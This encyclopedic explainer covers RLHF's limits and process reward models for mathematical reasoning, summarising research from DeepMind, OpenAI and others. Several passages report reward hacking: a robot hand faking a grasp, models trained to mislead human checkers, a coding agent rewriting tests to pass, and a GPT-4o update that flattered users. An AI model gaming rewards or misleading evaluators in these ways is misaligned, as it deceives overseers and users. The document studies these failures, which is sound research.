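# Step-by-step and recursive reward models as remedies for the limits of RLHF

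## What RLHF rewards and where its judgments fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly large language models, on people's judgments of their output. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, because people can often recognise the better of two answers even when they could not have written either. Christiano and colleagues popularised the modern form in 2017, and by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using it for their chat models. The training signal is only as good as people's judgments, which usually cover only the finished answer. Researchers have proposed two ways to improve these judgments. One is to score each step of the work. The other is to have trained models help people judge the next model, whose work is harder to judge, and then use that model to help judge the one after it.

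### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that can already follow instructions to some degree. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, without having to write an ideal answer or grade either one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

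Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

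Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula puts the chance that a person prefers Ramaphosa at $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. If the scores were swapped, the user's actual choice would have a probability of only 18%, and fitting would raise the Ramaphosa score and lower the Zuma score. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, since the formula uses only their difference. A high score is therefore only a prediction that people would pick this answer over a lower-scoring one, and does not mean that the answer is true or safe.

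In the last stage the model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the reference as a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from it. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, then rescales the results so that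 they sum to 1. At $\tau = 1$, the 1.5-point lead of the Ramaphosa answer raises its odds against the Zuma answer by a factor of about 4.5. At $\tau = 0.5$, the factor is about 20.

Apart from the reference model's existing tendencies, RLHF's only information about quality comes from human comparisons. If people consistently prefer a wrong answer, RLHF working as designed will make that answer more common.

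### Four limits

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues surveyed the known problems with RLHF. They sorted the problems by stage (the feedback, the reward model, the policy) and classed each as tractable or fundamental, though they acknowledged that the line between the two is not sharp. Better practice within RLHF could fix a tractable problem, while a fundamental one would need a different method or some other safeguard around RLHF. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still calls RLHF a cornerstone of post-training and cites the survey for its limits. The two fundamental problems that matter most here are judges who cannot evaluate work on difficult tasks and policies that exploit an imperfect reward. Research on mathematical reasoning adds two more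 problems, which concern what a judgment of only the finished answer leaves out.

A judge may be unable to tell whether an output is good. The survey by Casper and colleagues describes an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while watching two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. The survey classes this problem as tractable, and a second camera angle might have been enough to fix it. But more time and better information do not always help. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues that the survey cites, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit.

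Researchers dispute whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF the models were hardly more accurate, but the rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 on the programs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward model was not given the stories at all. The policy received them cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. When they gave both models the full stories, used a newer base model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward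 hacking disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the size of the original effect no longer looks reliable. The flaw they found also illustrates the limit of RLHF, since a judge without the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds.

A right answer can also hide wrong reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of four pens at £3 and two pads at £6. The correct working is 12 + 12 = 24. A pupil who forgets the pads and multiplies the four pens by the price of a pad also gets 24. Outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the result, treats the two solutions as equal. Process supervision gives feedback on the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on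 GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its annotators looked for trace errors, meaning mistakes in the written reasoning of a solution whose final answer is correct.

Two of their models had similar rates of wrong final answers: 23.5% for one trained only on final answers and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. But among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's contained reasoning errors, a difference that grading only final answers would have missed. Using a reward model to select among answers lowered the final-answer approach's rate of reasoning errors to 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for a model that used step labels in both training and selection. These rates are noisy. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if both annotators had to object to a solution, or as high as 22.8% if one objection was enough.

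The next difficulty is assigning credit to individual steps. Lambert notes that many RLHF implementations treat a whole completion as a single action. The learning algorithm then makes the entire text more or less likely based on one number, roughly how much better the completion was than average. If a ten-step derivation goes wrong at step seven, the six correct steps become less likely along with the faulty one. An outcome reward model (ORM) has the same problem because its training labels record only whether the final result was right or preferred. In the word-problem experiments, every step in the ORM's training data had the same label as the final answer.

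Giving a whole solution a single score is less damaging than it sounds, at least on easy material. Sound steps appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones, so with enough samples the difference between good and bad steps begins to show. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the ORM's scores agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Reinforcement learning against those scores reduced trace errors to 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be specific to the dataset. Some algorithms also train a separate model to estimate how good each token was, but they derive those estimates from the same rewards. The main drawback of a single score is probably that training needs more samples, and the number of extra samples should rise with the length of the solution.

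Finally, heavy optimisation exploits errors in the reward model. A reward model can predict people's choices well on average and still overrate certain answers, and training moves the policy toward those answers. In the formula for the best policy, one point of excess reward multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$. Best-of-N sampling, in which a developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, has the same effect without any training. If one answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above everything else, a single sample will have the flaw 1% of the time, and the best of a hundred samples will have it 63% of the time.

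Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task well. It leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary testing gives little warning of this because the optimised policy produces answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence of how well the reward model judges those answers. Casper and colleagues report the extreme case, in which language models trained without the drift penalty often end up writing nonsense.

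Optimising against a reward model can also make sycophancy more common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied prompts in which a user states a false belief, such as a wrong answer to a factual question. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophantic answers more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest, where corrections scored higher. Optimisation therefore amplifies whichever kind of reply the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the human comparisons, which links this limit to the first one.

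OpenAI met the same problem in a released product. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The small group of users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite some expert testers' reservations, then began withdrawing it three days later. The update included several other changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

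### What automatic checks solve

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace a learned judge with a verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned largely from such rewards. A sound check removes much of the first limit, because flattery can't raise the score, and much of the last, because there are no fitted scores with hidden errors.

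The two limits in the middle remain. The pupil who confused pens with pads still earns full marks, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding only final answers encourages guesswork and invented reasoning. A proof checker is an exception because it examines every inference of a formal proof. The credit problem may even get worse, because a long solution now earns a single bit, and Liu and colleagues note that successes can be rare. If the policy never solves a problem, every attempt scores zero, so the scores don't show which attempts are worth repeating.

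Models can also find other ways to exploit verifiable rewards. A test suite covers only some of the ways a program can fail, and Wang and colleagues note that a coding agent could rewrite the tests so that they pass. More importantly, many tasks cannot be checked this way. No script can establish whether medical advice was tactful or a policy memo sound, which is why Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, not a replacement.

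### Looking inside the work, or strengthening the judge

Process supervision uses a process reward model (PRM) to score each step of a piece of reasoning or action. The simplest way to train a PRM is on solutions in which people have marked the first error. Scoring each step directly addresses hidden errors and misplaced credit. The pen-and-pad solution is marked wrong at its first line, and the derivation keeps credit for its six sound steps. Whether process supervision also helps people judge work that is too hard for them to evaluate depends on the task. A line of school algebra is easier to check than a whole solution, but a step in a research plan may make sense only when read with the rest of the plan. Overoptimisation remains a danger because a PRM is also a fitted model, with errors that a policy can exploit.

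In recursive reward modelling, developers train a sequence of models, each of which helps people judge the next one's outputs, for example by writing a critique of their flaws. This targets the first limit. If the help works, people make fewer mistakes in their comparisons and the reward model has fewer exploitable errors, so the fourth limit should ease as well. Shapira and colleagues interpret their results as support for supervision based on explicit rules or other models, since it need not inherit human raters' biases. But such supervision may introduce new biases. Wang and colleagues caution that a reward based on an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots. A model that helps people judge could also pass its blind spots on to them.

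Step-by-step and recursive reward models can each fail where the other succeeds. An annotator who cannot follow a proof will label its steps no more reliably than its conclusion. A judge who has a model's help but grades only the conclusion will still give full marks for an answer of 24, even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Developers can combine the two methods by having a model help a person check individual steps.

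## Training a reward model on human labels for each step

Before a process reward model can score steps, people or other models have to judge many of them. The first labels came from people, and Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected them for grade-school word problems. About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI published about eighty times as many for competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Both teams split each solution into steps, asked people to find the first wrong step, trained a model to predict the labels, and used the model's scores to rank whole solutions.

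### From a solution to labelled steps

Most work treats each line of text as a step. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to write one step per line, intending to teach it only the format. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object that splitting at line breaks can separate parts of a single idea. It also produces many pieces when the reasoning is long, and each piece needs a label. They instead trained a model to mark the boundaries between steps by meaning.

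Labellers then read the steps in order. At OpenAI, they labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps until they computed scores. Uesato and colleagues asked labellers to mark only the first "major mistake", a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

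One labelled solution from OpenAI's data concerns the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The first two lines give a plan to compare prime factors, and the labeller marked both neutral. The third line reads $200{,}000 = 2^5 \cdot 10^4 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4$. But $2^5 \cdot 10^4$ is 320,000, and the labeller marked the step negative. The solution continues for thirteen more steps and ends with the answer 320,000, but the correct answer is 40,000.

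Both teams screened labelers for reliability. DeepMind admitted 21 of 91 candidates, and each of the 21 had found the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions. It later dropped the ratings of four labelers because they disagreed too often with the others. OpenAI required 75% agreement with its researchers' labels on 30 screening questions and mixed more test questions into the ordinary work.

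DeepMind's labellers worked with a correct reference solution. OpenAI's were given the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. Both datasets are therefore evidence of how well people can label steps when they know the answer, but only weak evidence of how well they can do it when nobody knows the answer.

### Why labelling stops at the first error

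Some of the steps after the false factorisation are sound, such as the count showing that 2 divides 20! eighteen times. The final step is harder to classify because it correctly takes the lower power of each shared prime, but one of those powers is wrong, which makes the result wrong. Labellers might disagree about this step, depending on whether they judge its logic or its result.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of such steps ill-defined and labels prefixes instead. A prefix is everything from the question up to a given step, and it counts as correct if it contains no error. If one prefix contains an error, every longer one does too, so the labels only need to record where the first error occurred. Uesato and colleagues labelled steps in this way, marking every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped supervising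 at the first negative step, so their model learned nothing from the rest of the solution.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" gives two further reasons for labeling steps only up to the first mistake. The first is that it keeps the comparison with outcome supervision fair. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both reveal that a mistake exists, and step labels add only its location. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a larger information advantage. The second reason is the labelers' workload. Someone checking a solution without an answer key must look for a first mistake anyway, so recording its position takes little extra work.

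The convention suits solutions that never recover from an error. Newer reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, so correct steps can follow incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues tested three public PRMs on solutions with correct final answers. The PRMs accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions in which every step was sound, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those with a mistake that was later corrected. A PRM that has learned to detect whether any error has occurred so far should reject a repaired solution, but its score is then a poor guide to whether the solution is worth keeping. Yang and colleagues continue labelling after an error. Under their rules, a step that builds on the mistake is incorrect, and a step that fixes it or begins a sound new approach is correct.

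### From labels to step scores

At the end of each step $i$, a PRM outputs a probability $p_i$ that the step is correct. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, give the usual training loss for a solution with $n$ labelled steps, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for the first error:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

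Suppose a labeller accepts two steps and rejects the third, and the model gives the three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. The loss is $-(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.7)/3$, or about 0.23. If the model had given the rejected step 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.88, and training would have pushed that score down sharply. Lightman and colleagues had their model predict each label as a single token, so they could train it with ordinary language-model code and score every step of a solution in one pass.

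Multiplying the three numbers inside the logarithms, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, gives 0.504, the probability the model assigns to the first error being at step three. Lowering the loss therefore raises the probability of the true error position, which is how *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) states the goal of training. For a solution without errors, the loss instead uses the product of all the step probabilities. The probabilities can be multiplied even though the steps depend on each other, because the labels stop at the first error and each $p_i$ therefore estimates the chance that step $i$ is correct given that all earlier steps were.

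### Combining step scores to rank solutions

To choose among solutions, a developer needs a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the reward model's correctness probabilities for the individual steps, and they interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. Other scoring rules can rank the same solutions differently, as three invented examples show.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean | Last step |
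|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Twelve steps at 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The top row has one step that is probably wrong. The product and the minimum both fall to 0.30 or below, while the mean stays at 0.78 because three good steps outweigh the bad one. This makes the mean a poor choice for mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof.

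The product has a different weakness in that it penalises length. Twelve sound steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.54, while four give 0.81. The long solution ranks just below the three-step solution with a doubtful middle step. This is a fault only if the scores are inaccurate. If each step really has a 5% chance of being wrong, a twelve-step solution has a 46% chance of containing an error, and the low score is correct. But if the model gives 0.95 to steps that are almost certainly right, the penalty is an artefact that grows with every step. The minimum avoids this problem, but it doesn't distinguish a solution with one weak step from a solution with five.

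The choice made little difference to accuracy in the OpenAI experiments. Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps either as correct or as incorrect. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of 500 test problems, a difference of four problems. They chose the product with neutral steps counted as correct, which scored highest, and acknowledged its slight bias against longer solutions.

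*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that using only the last step's score works badly for PRMs trained on OpenAI's human labels but much better for those trained on automatic labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) and offer an explanation. Human labels record whether each step is right, while a common kind of automatic label estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. With that kind of label, the last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same doubts repeatedly. The stopping rule probably contributes too, because a PRM that never trained on steps after a first error was not trained to give a low score to a plausible last step that follows one.

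*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested the length penalty directly by deleting one step from one of 32 solutions to each problem, then rescoring the shortened solution and ranking it against the other 31. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so the product of the step scores can rise even though the argument now has a gap. In all 14 pairings of seven reward models with two benchmarks, the top-ranked solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects for length. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points. For the one recent PRM whose developers recommend the product, however, the difference was only one to two points and could be chance.

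On unedited solutions, that PRM picked a correct answer for 447 of 500 grade-school problems under either rule, and for 372 (product) or 369 (geometric mean) of 500 harder ones. The two rules picked different solutions on 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the harder ones. Checking only final answers would miss most of these differences, which matter if someone intends to read the reasoning or train on it. All of these rules are for ranking finished solutions, and summing step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning raises other problems.

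### Results on grade-school problems

The similar final-answer error rates of 22.3% and 23.5% come from policies that used no reward model. The first policy imitated human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process supervision because the solutions spell out each step. The second started from a prompt with five worked examples, then trained on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. Both answered by majority vote over 96 samples. In the fuller results, which include reward models, trace error is an average over raters, and the brackets range from errors that both raters marked to errors that either marked.

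| Starting point and further training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Prompt, RL on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation, RL on final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
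| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Prompt, RL on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, RL on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, RL on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The direct test of a process reward model (PRM) against an outcome reward model (ORM) kept the imitation-trained policy fixed and changed only the reward model that selected its answers. The PRM had slightly lower final-answer error (14.1% against 14.8%) and trace error (3.5% against 4.4%). When the reward model also guided reinforcement learning, the ORM had marginally lower error on both measures. None of these gaps is large enough to favour either kind of label.

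The policy's starting point makes a much larger difference. Uesato and colleagues contrast a trace error of 3.8% for their process-based method with 12.4% for a policy that started from the prompt. A policy that first imitated human solutions, then had the same kind of training on final answers and the same kind of ORM selecting its output, had a trace error of 3.7%. The contrast between 12.4% and 3.8% therefore reflects both whether the policy learned from human-written steps and what rewarded it afterwards. Even the policy that started from the prompt reached 5.5% when it trained against ORM scores, without human labels on its steps.

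The PRM had little chance to perform differently from the ORM. After removing unreliable ratings, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, while they trained the ORM on 96 sampled solutions for each of about 7,100 problems. Because they had so few step labels, they started the PRM from the trained ORM and adjusted it gently. The experiment in effect compares an ORM with the same ORM after a little more training on step labels.

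Surprisingly, the ORM agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels (77%) on 913 steps that people had checked. Part of the difference arises because outcome labelling gives every step the same label as the final answer. If a solution goes wrong only at its last step, a model that cannot predict the mistake will rate the earlier steps highly, matching the human labels rather than the outcome labels.

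But the pattern also held when Uesato and colleagues looked only at last steps. There the two kinds of label differ only when wrong reasoning leads to a right answer, so the ORM's scores must have tracked the reasoning to some extent. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They expect outcome training to encourage sound reasoning less outside mathematics, because bad behaviour can earn a good result there, as when manipulating a user may raise reported satisfaction.

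The trace-error figures support only rough conclusions. For each model, two people checked each of 200 solutions that reached the correct answer. They agreed on 87% of them, but most solutions were fine, so even careless raters would often have agreed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.92 on the training data, where the task was to locate the first error. The researchers' explanation is that wrong answers usually result from a clear-cut mistake, while mistakes in solutions with right answers are subtler.

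Some of the errors barely count as errors. In one example, the model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". In another, an annotator objected to a blank line in a solution that the researchers would have accepted.

### Results on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a much harder set of competition-style problems. Their published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, they moved 4,500 from MATH's test set into training, which left 500 for evaluation.

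A version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematical text but no RLHF wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem. Choosing the solution with the highest PRM score gave the right final answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead over the ORM was 29 problems, and it grew with the number of samples. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more samples, a mild case of overoptimisation. The PRM showed no sign of this on those problems.

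The PRM still missed some kinds of mistake, especially in counting. In one problem about exchanging coloured balls, it accepted a step that counted five ways to swap a ball for one of the same colour. There were ten, since one player had two balls of that colour to choose from.

The study used the reward models only to choose among solutions from a fixed generator, and did not train the generator on their scores. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which is easy to misread as reinforcement learning on the generator. The experiments do not show what such training would do, or whether the claimed safety benefits of process supervision would follow. The announcement does say that it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

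Another weakness of the large-scale comparison is that the two reward models learned from very different data. The ORM had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many as the PRM. The PRM's data came from a selection process that favoured wrong answers, so only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct. An ORM trained on that set would have seen mostly wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues tried adding the selected solutions to the ORM's random ones, but this did not improve it. Each model was the best they could build with its kind of feedback, but the gap between them does not isolate the effect of step labels.

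A smaller experiment does this better. It used models with about 200 times less pretraining compute, and the large PRM stood in for human labellers to save money. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The researchers then trained reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of feedback:

- the large PRM's step labels, up to the first error;
- the large PRM's verdict on whether the solution contained any error;
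- a check of the final answer against the key.

Reward models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, measured by whether the solution they ranked highest out of 500 had the right final answer. Training on the large PRM's overall judgment of each solution also worked better than training on the answer key, because the large PRM did not give credit for right answers that rested on faulty reasoning. This experiment is the study's strongest evidence that marking where an error lies helps train a reward model, since the solutions were the same and only the feedback differed. The labels came from a model rather than people, but the answer key decided the final scores, so copying the large PRM's mistakes would not have improved them.

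Lightman and colleagues also tested the large reward models on 234 questions from recent exams, published after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. (Their text gives the total as 224, but the subject counts add up to 234.) With 100 samples per question, the PRM solved 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The ORM did worse than voting on calculus, chemistry and physics, and beat it overall only because of the competition questions. The PRM beat voting in all four groups, by 4.5 to 20 percentage points. Each group had only 45 to 84 questions, so the individual margins are uncertain, but the consistent lead suggests that what the PRM learned applies beyond a single benchmark.

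The scores are now out of date because later models have saturated MATH. By early 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported 87.1% on MATH from a 7-billion-parameter model with a majority vote over eight samples. They also trained a PRM of that size on PRM800K. When it was used to choose the best of eight solutions on seven benchmarks, it averaged 64.9%, slightly below the 66.2% of majority voting. A PRM's advantage over voting in 2023, with a different generator and hundreds of samples, may not hold in other settings.

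### Choosing which solutions to label

An expert's time is poorly spent labelling mistakes that the PRM can already detect. Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly even though the final answer did not match the key. Apart from occasional grading errors, such a solution must contain a faulty step that the PRM failed to detect, and a person can point it out. Choosing training examples by how much the model can learn from them is called active learning. The team collected most of PRM800K in ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds so that each batch targeted its remaining weaknesses.

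The researchers measured the benefit of selecting solutions in the small-scale setting. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing ones with wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. By comparing how fast accuracy rose with and without selection, they estimated that selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

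That number comes from fitted trend lines, and the largest selected set fell a little below its line. It also applies to only a single round of selection. When the researchers retrained the selecting model repeatedly, as they had when collecting PRM800K, training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the results were no better. Human labels cost too much for a full-scale comparison, so the benefit of the ten rounds remains unmeasured.

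This method also depends on an answer key, since without one nobody knows which convincing solutions are wrong. Duan and colleagues instead choose which solutions to label by how uncertain their PRM is. The PRM has several output heads, each of which scores every step. A solution goes to the labeller if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads disagree or their average is not confident enough. In a test on 100,000 solutions, a PRM trained this way found errors as well as one trained on all of them, with half the labels. The labeller was a stronger reasoning model, so the saving in human effort is an extrapolation. The selection rule would, however, work on problems without known answers.

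### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In both DeepMind's and OpenAI's experiments, the PRM led to fewer final-answer errors than the ORM, but the size of the improvement differed. The PRM reduced errors by about 5% on DeepMind's grade-school problems, from 14.8% to 14.1%, and by about 21% on MATH in OpenAI's study. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from comparing OpenAI's results with the 22.3% and 23.5% from the grade-school study, which describe two ways of training a policy, whereas OpenAI compared reward models.

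Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest to the amount of step-level data. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the amounts of both grew. DeepMind similarly compared a small amount of process supervision with a large amount of outcome supervision, using 1,560 solutions with step labels and several hundred thousand with outcome labels. The amount of data is probably the main reason, although the supporting curve comes from labels written by a model, and neither team varied only the number of human labels.

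The stronger base model seems to matter less. OpenAI's small models also benefited from step labels, though only with the large PRM supplying them. Step labels should be more valuable on harder problems, because when nearly every solution contains an error, labeling a whole solution "wrong" gives little information. But the PRM beat the ORM at every level of difficulty in MATH, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

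The selection methods differed too. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 samples and used weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The result therefore depends partly on how many samples agree, which probably reduces the effect of swapping one reward model for another. OpenAI picked the highest-scoring solution from as many as 1,860, so a single overrated mistake can decide the outcome and a more reliable reward model can make a bigger difference.

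Finally, the studies measured different things. DeepMind paid people to check the reasoning behind correct answers. OpenAI graded the selected solutions by final answer alone, so its much larger dataset provides no estimate of trace error, the fault that step labels target most directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that grading by answers can also penalize a PRM for rightly rejecting a solution that reaches the correct answer through a flawed step. For example, their own PRM trained on PRM800K was no better than voting at picking answers, but it located first errors more accurately than PRMs trained on larger sets of automatic labels.

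If the two results differ because of the number of step labels, cost becomes the main obstacle to using them. OpenAI needed hundreds of thousands of judgments from screened labellers for one kind of mathematics, and harder subjects would require scarcer experts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for process reward models.

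## Producing step labels without human annotators

When a problem has a known answer, a program can label the steps of a solution by having a language model try to finish it from each step and checking the results against that answer. A strong model can also judge the steps directly. Some methods use no step labels and extract step scores from a model trained only on whether final answers were right. The newest reward models write out a check of each step before scoring it, and need few step labels or none. These methods are all much cheaper than expert annotation, but each makes different kinds of mistakes.

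### Estimating a step's value from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They start from a problem with a known answer and a solution split into steps. After each step, a language model called the completer writes $N$ separate rollouts, each running to a final answer, and a program compares those answers with the key. If rollout $j$ ends in answer $a_j$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the step can receive a soft or a hard label:

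$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of rollouts with } a_j = a^*}{N} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The PRM then trains on these labels much as it would on human ones.

If a step contains a false calculation but the completer corrects it in 3 of 8 rollouts, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, so the "any success" rule trains the PRM to rate the false step as good. A sound step can also be marked as bad, because both labels are 0 when the problem is so hard that all 8 rollouts fail. Rollouts measure the chance that a particular completer will succeed from a given step, which depends on the completer's skill and the difficulty of the remaining work as well as on the step itself. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, therefore argue that rollout labels train something closer to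 a value model, which predicts future success, than to a judge of whether the current step is correct.

A wrong step can even get a perfect label. The pupil who multiplied four pens by the price of a pad has already written the correct total, 24, so a completer that repeats that total will match the answer key every time.

Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because a sound step on a hard problem and a false step that the completer occasionally repairs might both lead to the right answer 5% of the time. If one success is enough to label a step "good", each has a 34% chance of getting that label with 8 rollouts and an 81% chance with 32. The extra rollouts make the label more likely to be right for the sound step but wrong for the false one. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on three million training examples and found that performance fell as the threshold rose. They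 recommend accepting a step if any rollout succeeds.

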